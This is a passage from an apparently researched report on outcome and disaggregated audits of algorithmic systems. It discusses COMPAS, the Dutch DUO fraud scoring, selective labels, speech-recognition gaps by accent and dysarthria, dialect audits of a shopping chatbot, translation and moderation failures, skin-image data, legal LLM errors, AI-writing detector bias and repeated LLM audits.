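The COMPAS dispute also began with an outcome audit. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

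Northpointe, the developer, replied that a medium or high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Among those with such a rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The table below shows approximate counts per 100 defendants of each race, calculated from the published rates.

| Rating and outcome | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk, arrested again | 37 | 20 |
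| Medium or high risk, not arrested again | 22 | 14 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 14 | 19 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 27 | 47 |

A medium or high rating was right for 37 of 59 Black defendants (63%) and 20 of 34 white defendants (59%). This accuracy matters most to a judge reading the rating, and it supports Northpointe. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 22 of 49 Black defendants (45%) and 14 of 61 white defendants (23%) had still been rated medium or high. That risk matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend, and it supports ProPublica. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica described the disagreement in much the same way, as the view of the tool's customers against the view of the people it scores. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect tool could not have satisfied both sides, because about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants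 were arrested again.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had made a mistake in putting the dataset together, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also made medium and high ratings look more reliable than they were. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive rate hardly changed. That rate counts only people who did not reoffend, and the faulty dataset mainly had too many people who did.

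A more serious problem for both sides is that neither knew who had committed another crime. In ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the outcome measured was a new arrest, and the full range of offences included driving with an expired licence. If police catch offenders in one group more often, even a score that predicts arrests perfectly makes that group look more dangerous than it is.

Northpointe's defence is therefore similar to saying that the care score predicted cost equally well for both races. Obermeyer and colleagues could check cost against blood tests, but courts have no comparable measure of undetected crimes. The COMPAS records therefore can't show whether the tool exaggerated the risk that Black defendants posed or accurately reflected a difference in behaviour.

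### Fraud checks on Dutch students

In the Netherlands, a rule much simpler than COMPAS led to discrimination against thousands of students. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from home, and some students claimed it while still living with their parents. According to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, DUO gave more than 350,000 students a risk score between 2012 and 2023. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. Staff used the scores to help decide whose homes to visit, and DUO could fine students and reclaim their grants.

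The rule did not mention ethnicity, and the discrimination went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2023, journalists reported that students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases about reclaimed grants. DUO lost one case in four, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The 98% figure was alarming but hard to interpret, because students who go to court may differ from others who are fined. The minister suspended the risk score, ordered random checks instead and commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC.

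PwC concluded in March 2024 that DUO had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities. The rule's criteria were part of the cause, because they were more likely to apply to these students. Staff also contributed by how they chose students to investigate, for instance by checking more of those in areas where many immigrants lived (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

DUO had no data on students' origins, so the early investigations relied on surnames and estimates. The non-profit Algorithm Audit then obtained totals for each group from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which could link students to their countries of birth and origin. Even among students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent received more visits than others, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The score alone cannot easily explain a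 difference between students with similar scores, so this finding fits PwC's criticism of the staff.

Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin, using records of almost 300,000 students from 2014 and 2019. Their program put all the students in one cluster, then repeatedly split the cluster in which the risk ratings varied most. It tested the most unusual cluster on records it had not used to form the clusters, which reduces false alarms. The cluster that the rule treated worst had more vocational students and more students living near their parents. In the official statistics, both characteristics were more common among students with a non-European background.

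This method can show an auditor where to look, but in DUO's case the first step was almost circular. The rule gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents, so a search for high-scoring students predictably found them. Someone still had to know who those students were to recognise ethnic discrimination. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for assessment by human experts, which seems right. The tool would be more informative for a complex model whose criteria nobody can read.

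The DUO audits mainly compared how often students from different groups received a high rating or a visit. They did not establish how much fraud each group committed. European law can allow a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. DUO would have had to defend its rule with evidence that the rule found fraud better than the alternatives. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission found DUO had not sufficiently investigated alternatives.

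### What the students received

The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and decided to cancel all fines and repayments from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports that this affects about 10,000 current and former students and should cost €61 million.

In April 2026 the government added compensation for the harm the checks had caused. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science accepts that the state is liable because DUO broke data protection law and the ban on discrimination, and its home visits violated students' privacy.

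| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited in 2012–2023, no fine or repayment | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited in 2012–2023, fine or repayment | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited during trials in 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | The same amounts, but they must contact DUO |

The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubt it will be objective. The government will pay for independent legal advice.

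The ministry accepts that some of the money will go to people who really did live with their parents, because DUO obtained the evidence against them unlawfully too. In *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026), a member of parliament, objected to parts of the scheme but agreed that people wrongly accused of fraud should receive compensation. The dispute arose partly from how DUO chose its targets. Unfair selection does not mean that every accusation was false, and it may now be impossible to find out which ones were.

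### People whose outcomes nobody knows

DUO's records contain information about fraud only for the students it investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome used to train or audit a model, and here the system's decisions determined which students had one.

Selective labels can make a biased system look accurate. Suppose an agency has two groups of 10,000 students, and 5% of each group commit fraud. If inspectors visit 1,000 students in group A and 3,000 in group B, they will find about 50 cases in A and 150 in B. A new model trained on these case counts will rate group B as three times as risky as group A. If the agency uses the model to assign inspectors, it will send more of them to group B and find more cases there.

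Dividing by the number of visits would show the equal fraud rates in this example, but only if the inspectors had chosen students at random within each group. If they used tips or visited only the most suspicious addresses, the fraud rate among visited students is a poor guide to the rate among everyone else. Random checks avoid this problem because they include students whose scores would not have led to a visit. They find less fraud per visit than score-based checks if the score predicts fraud, so an agency could make a fraction of its checks random and keep those results for audits.

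This problem is harder to solve in courts, because nobody can observe whether a defendant jailed until trial would have committed a crime if released. Judges release the defendants they consider safer, perhaps for reasons that are not in the records. Releasing defendants at random would provide the missing data, but few people would accept this for dangerous defendants. The care score was much easier to audit because the hospital kept medical records for patients whether or not they joined the programme.

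### When help changes the outcome

A decision can also change the outcome that an auditor wants to measure. Colleges that predict which students will drop out face this problem, because they use the predictions to try to keep those students enrolled.

Suppose a dropout predictor flags 100 students in each of two groups, and 80 in each group would leave if nobody helped them. The college gives tutors only to the flagged students in group A, and 40 of them leave, compared with 80 in group B. The tool is equally accurate for both groups, and the college is treating group B worse. But an auditor who looks only at the flags and the outcomes will conclude that the tool is right 80% of the time for group B and 40% for group A.

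To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs to know who received help and how well it works. If there are too few tutors for all the flagged students, the college could assign them by lottery and compare the students who got one with those who did not. Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same problem, because the care programme might have improved the health of the patients it enrolled. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect on the health measures they used.

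### Faults in the labels and missing data

Even a complete set of outcomes can be biased, because hospital records miss illnesses that nobody has diagnosed. If illnesses went undiagnosed more often in Black patients in the study of the care score, the real difference in illness at equal scores was larger than the researchers found. Blood tests are more objective than diagnoses, but the records include results only for tests that a doctor ordered.

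Obermeyer and colleagues also give examples of bad labels outside medicine. A credit model, for example, may predict an outcome that depends on income and so repeat inequalities in pay. An auditor therefore needs at least one outcome that does not have the same flaw as the training label. Where no such outcome exists, as with undetected crime, the audit can only show how well the tool predicts what the institution records.

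Many institutions also do not know which groups people belong to. EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. This protects privacy but makes discrimination harder to detect, so the DUO auditors needed help from the statistics office. Group totals were enough to compare how often students in each group received visits. An auditor studying disabled students of non-European descent would need figures for that combination, which the agency may never have collected.

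Data on race can also be too crude. The study of the care score used the race categories patients had reported to the hospital. It counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, even if they had also given another ethnicity, and the researchers acknowledge that this approach did not allow them to study people with overlapping racial and ethnic identities. Guessing ethnicity from surnames, as some of the early work on DUO did, is worse because it misclassifies some people and may miss those whose families have adopted a common local name.

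### What staff do with a score

An outcome audit can measure a score, the decision that follows it or both, and the results for the score and the decision can differ. At DUO, staff seem to have added bias of their own. At the hospital, doctors left most of the score's bias in place. A court could have a well-calibrated score and still treat defendants unfairly if judges followed high scores for one group and ignored them for another.

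Researchers can separate these effects if the institution records the score, the recommendation shown to staff, the final decision and the reason for any change. For example, an auditor might find that a hospital enrols 30% of Black patients and 40% of white patients with the same score and the same illnesses in a care programme. Retraining the model would not close that gap, so the hospital would need to examine how doctors offer the programme and whether some patients refuse it because they cannot get to the appointments.

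### Outcome audits of language models

The systems in these audits gave a number or a category, and none was an LLM. Outcome audits of LLMs in actual use are very rare, even though many people now rely on LLMs for advice and translation. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a review, found that peer-reviewed outcome evaluations of LLMs for clinical translation or multilingual communication with patients were "largely absent" from the studies it collected.

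Researchers still mostly use invented cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), published in November, found that the models it tested did not reproduce the racial and sex disparities that earlier research had found in human assessments of pain. But the models had to give short answers in a fixed format, and the paper leaves open whether this prevented disparities from appearing. The models also recommended different doses, and the paper leaves the question of whether such differences affect patients to future research.

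Audits are scarce probably in part because an LLM's work is harder to reconstruct than a risk score. The care score gave each patient a single number, which the hospital stored. An LLM may give a long answer that depends on the exact wording of the prompt, and its developer may replace the model a few months later. If the hospital saves only the doctor's final note, nobody can tell which parts came from the model.

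A clinic could audit an LLM that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. It would need to save each message, the model's version and answer, and what staff did next. It could then compare the share of patients with "routine" messages in each language who went to hospital as an emergency within a week. If the true rates were 1% for one language and 2% for another, the clinic would need about 2,300 routine messages in each language to detect the difference reliably. A large clinic might receive that many in a common language within months, but for a rare language it would probably have to pool records with other clinics that use the same model in the same way.

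## Tests of which languages, accents and groups a system fails to serve

A clinic that audits its message-sorting model can compare only the languages patients write in. People whose language the model cannot read may give up and telephone instead, so the clinic's message records omit them. Researchers look for such people in two ways that don't depend on past decisions. A disaggregated test measures a system's errors separately for each group. A data inventory counts the examples of each group in the training and test data, including groups with none.

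### How the two methods work

Suppose a hospital wants software to transcribe patients' phone calls. It first decides which groups to compare, based on who calls. It then collects recordings from each group, has a person transcribe them, and counts the software's errors for each group. Finally, it lists the groups with few or no recordings. The results might look like this.

| Callers | Share of calls | Test recordings | Words wrong |
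|---|---|---|---|
| Local accent | 85% | 900 | 5% |
| Polish accent | 12% | 100 | 15% |
| Speech affected by a stroke | 3% | 0 | Unknown |

The average error rate over the 1,000 recordings is 6%, assuming they are about equally long. It would still be 6% if the software got 90% of stroke patients' words wrong, because the test includes no stroke patients. Without the last row, readers couldn't tell an untested group from one without problems.

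The choice of groups to compare also affects whether a test finds bias. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested models that write down speech sounds instead of words. Men and women had similar error rates in three datasets, so reporting results by sex alone would have made the models look fair. But in one of those datasets, speakers in the "Latino" and "Asian" accent groups had the highest error rates.

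### Counting the wrong words

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a person's:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. In the example below, a pharmacist says, "Do not take the tablets with milk."

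| Spoken | do | not | take | the | tablets | with | – | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | do | – | take | the | tables | with | the | milk |
| Error | | left out | | | replaced | | added | |

Three errors in seven spoken words give an error rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words. Every error also counts equally, although losing "not" could harm the patient and the extra "the" makes no difference.

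### Black and white speakers in 2020

The best-known test is the speech recognition study mentioned earlier, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using recordings matched by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, the services failed on 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers.

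The word error rate in speech recognition was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women. The median for Black speakers was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester speakers used fewer features of African American English, so dialect probably explains much of the racial gap, although the number of speakers in each place was small.

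To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared how well the services handled identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large, so the services had more trouble with pronunciation than with grammar or vocabulary.

One weakness of the study is that the Black and white speakers came from different interview projects in different parts of the country. Scott, Liang and colleagues avoided this in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) by using one set of recordings from Washington State, in which everyone read similar word lists. Average error was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. But each group had only four speakers, and the researchers ran the tests in 2022. Neither study measures how well today's services work for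 Black customers.

### Newer systems and other accents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer systems have closed such gaps. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English speakers with different accents. For each set, they subtracted the error rate for a standard American or British accent from that for the accent with the highest average error rate.

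The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish compared with southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese compared with American speakers reading *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it began to widen again with the latest releases.

Newer systems were sometimes much worse for particular accents. On one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS, built to cover over 1,000 languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model from OpenAI. When a system did worse than an earlier one on the same set, its error rate rose by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for mainstream American speakers. A company that installs the newest model may therefore make its service worse for some customers even as its average accuracy improves.

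These results probably exaggerate the typical gap, because Metzger and colleagues picked the accent with the worst results from as many as 22 in each set. With only 16 systems, a moderate improvement over time could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The study is therefore better evidence that progress is unreliable than that there has been no progress.

### Why developers miss the gaps

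Metzger and colleagues also listed the English tests that developers had reported for the ten model families in the study. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations used data meant to cover several accents. Developers reported tests on mainstream American English for every family, but for four families they reported no tests meant to cover several accents. A developer would notice before release if a new version got worse at American English, but probably nobody would notice if it got worse at Nkore-accented English.

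A large test that includes a few accented recordings can still hide a system's errors on them. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has 29 hours of accented English among about 1,800 transcribed hours, so even a high error rate in those 29 hours would barely change the average. Developers can see the problem only if they calculate the error rate for accented speech separately.

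Adding languages doesn't necessarily help with accents. FLEURS, a multilingual test set, recruited native speakers of each language, and its English speakers mostly sound American. A system can cover hundreds of languages and still struggle with the English of people who grew up speaking one of them.

Some speech recognition systems fail because they misidentify the language before transcribing it. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper's language detection was 100% accurate on Midwestern American English but 61.4% on Malaysian-accented English.

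Speech recognition errors could do the most harm in an emergency. *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system to help dispatchers understand Caribbean callers, cites a test in which Whisper Large got 89% of words wrong in Jamaican Patois. Researchers cut this to 30% by training a smaller Whisper model on Patois recordings from a collection of about 43 hours that they had built. *TRIDENT* concludes from their formula relating errors to data and model size that more data helps more than a bigger model. But by that formula, doubling the data cuts errors by 17%, only slightly more than the 16% from doubling the model's size. The stronger argument for collecting data is that developers need Patois recordings to test a model of any size.

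### Speech disorders

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which nerve or brain damage weakens control of the muscles used in speech. Causes include cerebral palsy, strokes and Parkinson's disease. Many people with dysarthria also have trouble using a keyboard, so they could benefit more than most from voice control.

In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services over two days in September 2025. They used 732 recordings of eight people, grouped by how severe their dysarthria was.

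| Severity | Speakers | Best service's word error rate | Worst service's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

A single average for people with dysarthria would be misleading, because some services work almost perfectly for mild cases and none is usable for severe ones. Even among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, the average across services ranged from 49% to 78%. The table shows how wide the range is, but it covers too few people to predict how well a service will work for a particular patient. The recordings are also public, so some models may have trained on them, which would make the results too optimistic.

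LLMs that accept audio did no better than ordinary speech recognition on severely dysarthric speech, though they might be expected to guess unclear words from context. GPT-4o sometimes replied in the wrong language. Telling it to transcribe the English speech word for word cut its error rate from 60.1% to about 53%. Similar instructions didn't consistently help Google's Gemini models.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. People who stop using a service for this reason no longer appear in its logs, so a developer who tests only on recordings from current users will underestimate the problem.

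### A shopping assistant and a missing "is"

Systems that read text can also perform worse on some dialects. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, propose a test that needs only black-box access. An auditor collects real user questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends every version to the chatbot and compares the quality of the answers. The test checks whether people get the help they asked for, rather than what the model would write about them in a hypothetical trial.

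Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They took Amazon's published example questions and rewrote them in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. They also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors, and entered all 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app.

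Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. Leaving out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"), had an especially large effect. Rufus got 6 of 108 product questions wrong (6%) when they included the verb, but 25 of 36 (69%) when otherwise identical questions left it out, because it searched for other products instead of answering. Developers can use a result this specific to work out what to fix, which they couldn't do with only an average score for each dialect.

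The audit's main weakness is that a program, Multi-VALUE, wrote the dialect prompts. It changes grammar but little vocabulary, and it left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the originals, so the test may have missed problems that real speakers have. Harvey and colleagues accept that their audit shows bias against certain kinds of text, not against Black Americans or Singaporeans. They would prefer to collect questions from speakers of each dialect, but outside auditors often can't afford to.

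An auditor can save time by testing a copy of a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, from GPT-4o mini and instructions they found online that were supposedly Rufus's. The copy agreed with the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they couldn't use it to measure how often customers would get wrong answers.

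The paper also casts some doubt on earlier dialect research. Hofmann and colleagues' experiments on covert racism used tweets in African American English, paired with standard versions written by paid workers. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers often made the tweets more formal and removed swear words. In over 10% of Harvey and colleagues' comparisons, the original contained more swearing than the standard version. Some of the models' harsher judgments may therefore have been caused by swearing or informality rather than dialect.

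### Translation and moderation

People who use a translation tool usually can't read one of the two languages, so they may not notice a serious error. In October 2017 the newspaper Haaretz reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released him after a few hours.

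Arabic has plenty of written text to train on, but much of it is in Standard Arabic rather than the dialects people use with friends. Burmese has far less text of any kind. In 2018 Reuters found a Burmese post on Facebook that urged people to kill Muslims in Myanmar. Facebook's tool translated it into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". A filter or moderator working only from the English would have let the post through.

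Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese (two in early 2015, according to Reuters), so it was largely unable to see what people in Myanmar were posting. The company later admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in the country, where the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims out in 2017. Nobody can say how much of the violence better moderation would have prevented.

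Translation has improved greatly since then, but overall accuracy is still a poor measure of how well a system handles a small language. For each language it serves, a platform should report both the share of dangerous posts it misses and the share of harmless posts it removes. Otherwise it could make its Burmese filter stricter, catch more threats and not notice that it was also deleting people's warnings about them.

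Filters for harmful content can also widen coverage gaps in future models. Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that these filters disproportionately remove text by or about minority groups from training data. Future models are then trained on less of those groups' language and are likely to process it less accurately.

### Skin images and flaws in medical data

Doctors use image classifiers to help decide whether a mole might be cancer. In a 2022 review, David Wen and colleagues catalogued 21 freely available collections of skin images, about 107,000 pictures in all. Only about 2% of the images were labelled with the patient's skin type, and only 11 of those showed brown, dark brown or black skin. The unlabelled images may include more pictures of darker skin, but a developer can't tell how many or test a model on them separately.

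The same year, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers on 656 images chosen to cover a range of skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. All three were worse at recognising cancer on dark skin than on light skin. A missed cancer is no less dangerous in people with dark skin, but skin cancer is rarer among them, which makes the images harder to collect.

In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing), a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It checks a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex or the year of a photograph, the tool estimates how well the attribute predicts the diagnosis (its utility) and how easily a model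 could infer it from the image or text (its detectability). A model could use an attribute that scores high on both as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

A cancer clinic may photograph moles next to a ruler to track their growth, while a general clinic does not. A model trained on images from both can learn to associate rulers with cancer, and then miss a tumour in a patient's phone picture taken without a ruler. In a set of skin images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks. In a set of medical notes, it rated the doctor's specialty as a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An auditor who checked only sex and race would have missed these risks.

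However, G-AUDIT can't replace an inventory. If every picture in a dataset shows light skin, skin tone can't predict the diagnosis within that dataset, so the utility of skin tone is zero. The tool would find no risk of a shortcut, even though a model trained on the pictures might be useless for most of the world's population. The tool also can't assess an attribute that nobody recorded.

### Courts that legal tools know less about

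A legal tool can be reliable for one court but not for another in the same country. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked several LLMs questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The models gave false answers least often about Supreme Court cases and most often about cases from district courts, which hold trials. They also tended to do better on appeals courts that cover New York and California than on those in the middle of the country. People write more about famous courts, so the models' training data probably included more text about them.

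Those models are now old, and newer tools search a database of cases instead of relying on their training data, but they still can't find a judgment the database lacks. Before using such a tool, a law firm or advice service should ask for a list of the courts and years covered, then test the tool on questions from its own area. These checks matter most for people without a lawyer, who are least likely to notice that an answer comes from another jurisdiction's law.

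### AI-writing detectors

Many universities use software to estimate whether AI wrote a student's essay, and a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. In 2023 researchers tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays and almost none of the American ones. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary, so using AI could lower a student's risk of being flagged.

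The researchers blamed perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. AI tends to write predictable text, and so do people with a small vocabulary. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the test with a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, and added essays in Czech.

| Test | Non-native writers flagged | Native writers flagged |
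|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors in 2023, English (average) | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Plagramme, same English essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme, Czech essays | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Plagramme, Czech essays by advanced writers | 0% | 3.5% |

Al Ali and colleagues conclude that detectors have improved considerably and show no systematic bias in Czech, where non-native writers make more grammar mistakes and so produce less predictable text. But the improvement in English looks larger than it is, because the researchers chose Plagramme after noticing that it performed well, whereas 61.3% is an average over good and bad detectors, the best of which flagged 48% in 2023. A tool that flags 21 of 91 essays by honest non-native writers and none by native writers is still badly biased. The Czech samples are also small; the 3.5% in the last row is one essay out of 29.

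Al Ali and colleagues also trained their own detector, which at first seemed to favour native speakers. The native pupils' essay files contained an unusual space character, which the detector treated as a sign of human writing. Replacing it with an ordinary space cut accuracy on those essays from 71.6% to 42.4%, below the 52.4% for non-native writers. A test that compares groups can therefore produce a false gap, or hide a real one, if each group's examples come from a different source.

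The 2023 comparison had a similar weakness, because exam candidates in China and 13-year-olds in America differ in much more than their first language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) instead ran 13 detectors on the same manuscripts before and after a professional editor improved the English. The manuscripts were by researchers who are not native English speakers. On texts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates for the unedited versions ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing cut the rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT.

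A detector that flags every manuscript is useless but treats native and non-native writers alike, so a test for bias has to compare the two groups. Park and colleagues had no texts by native authors, so they show that style affects the scores but don't measure the gap between the groups. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. They tested research tools with their standard settings, not the products most universities buy.

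Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, do better on human writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from either on 200 texts, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, so the result is weak evidence about students learning English. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT, but the rates were higher when the label "mixed" counted as AI use.

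AI detectors can flag students who write their own essays and have AI correct the English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts lightly edited by AI, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These aren't strictly false positives, since AI did change the text. But if a university allows such editing, a flag isn't evidence of cheating, and students who use AI to translate will be flagged more often than others. Both detectors missed over 96% of AI-written texts after software had disguised them.

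A low average error rate can also hide a high rate for one group. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) reports that Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector after calculating that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had checked in a year. If 5% of papers came from non-native writers, an average of about 1% could mean 0.5% for native writers and 10% for non-native writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin says it found a significant difference between these groups only in texts under 300 words. The paper also reports anecdotal evidence of similar mistakes about autistic writers. Turnitin may be right, but universities can check by running the detector on essays that international students wrote before 2022, with the students' permission.

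Outside tests matter because a teacher may be the first to notice a problem. In The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), Taylor Hahn, a Johns Hopkins instructor, describes how Turnitin flagged most of a student's paper. He could defend the student because they had gone through the outline and drafts together. Do argues that a detector's score should never be enough to prove misconduct, which is the right rule because error rates vary so much.

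### Why matched-input tests miss these gaps

A matched-input test can miss a coverage gap because the gap often lies in the part of the input that the test leaves unchanged. For example, a researcher might label one copy of a photograph of a mole "Black patient" and another "white patient". If the photograph shows pale skin, the classifier may answer correctly both times and still fail on dark skin. Similarly, changing a caller's name in a file doesn't test the system on a different accent.

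Researchers can test whether pronunciation or grammar causes errors by recording different people saying the same words, as Koenecke and colleagues did, or by rewriting a question in another dialect. But they still need real speakers or detailed knowledge of how a group speaks, so they must already know that the group exists. A matched test also misses failures that affect both versions equally. For example, if a chatbot can't understand Burmese, comparing how it serves a Burmese man and a Burmese woman won't reveal the problem.

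### Who can supply the missing data

The people a system fails are the obvious source of test recordings, but they have good reasons to be careful about providing them. A voice recording can identify someone and reveal an illness, and a company may use it for purposes the speaker never agreed to. It also seems unfair to ask people for unpaid help with a product that serves them poorly. The Washington State recordings that Scott and colleagues used are a better model, because the speakers agreed to take part, were paid and described their own ethnicity.

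Deployers can often reach people whom developers can't. A hospital could invite patients with dysarthria to read 50 sentences that contain nothing about their health, and let them withdraw the recordings later. It shouldn't save their calls without telling them. For a small language, a community organisation could keep the recordings, run each developer's system on them and publish only the error rates. This would stop developers from training on the test recordings.

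Some people can improve a speech recognition system without sharing their voice. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, trained Whisper on a few hundred recordings of himself that never left his own equipment (Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*). The word error rate of the larger of two models fell from 30% to 12% on 100 new sentences. He then built a phone app that repeats his words in a clear synthetic voice.

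Condado is a programmer, and most people with dysarthria would need help to do the same, although he and Lobo have published instructions for relatives and carers. A private model also leaves the public one unchanged. But people could use the same approach to fill gaps in the evidence, by reading a standard set of sentences to a program on their own device and sending the developer only the number of errors and whatever details about themselves they choose to share.

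## Experiments on how long and how far an audit result holds

Speech recognition systems sometimes got worse for particular accents when a new version came out, so a hospital can't rely on a test of last year's version. Other audits have the same weakness. Even if the auditor measures a system correctly and the developer doesn't cheat, the result may not hold a year later, or for a system that combines several models, a differently worded prompt or another task.

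### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same matched-input test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from five providers read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles varied the founder's gender, origin and university. The three rounds took 248,400 calls to the models.

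The clearest effect was a preference for founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over those from less prestigious universities. This preference and a smaller one for women appeared in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. Facchini does not call the university preference unfair, since investors may have an economic reason for it, but the effect is large enough to track over time.

The direction of these preferences lasted longer than the models did.

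| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI, which hosted it, withdrew it from the service Facchini had used |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still offered it under the same name, but it behaved differently |

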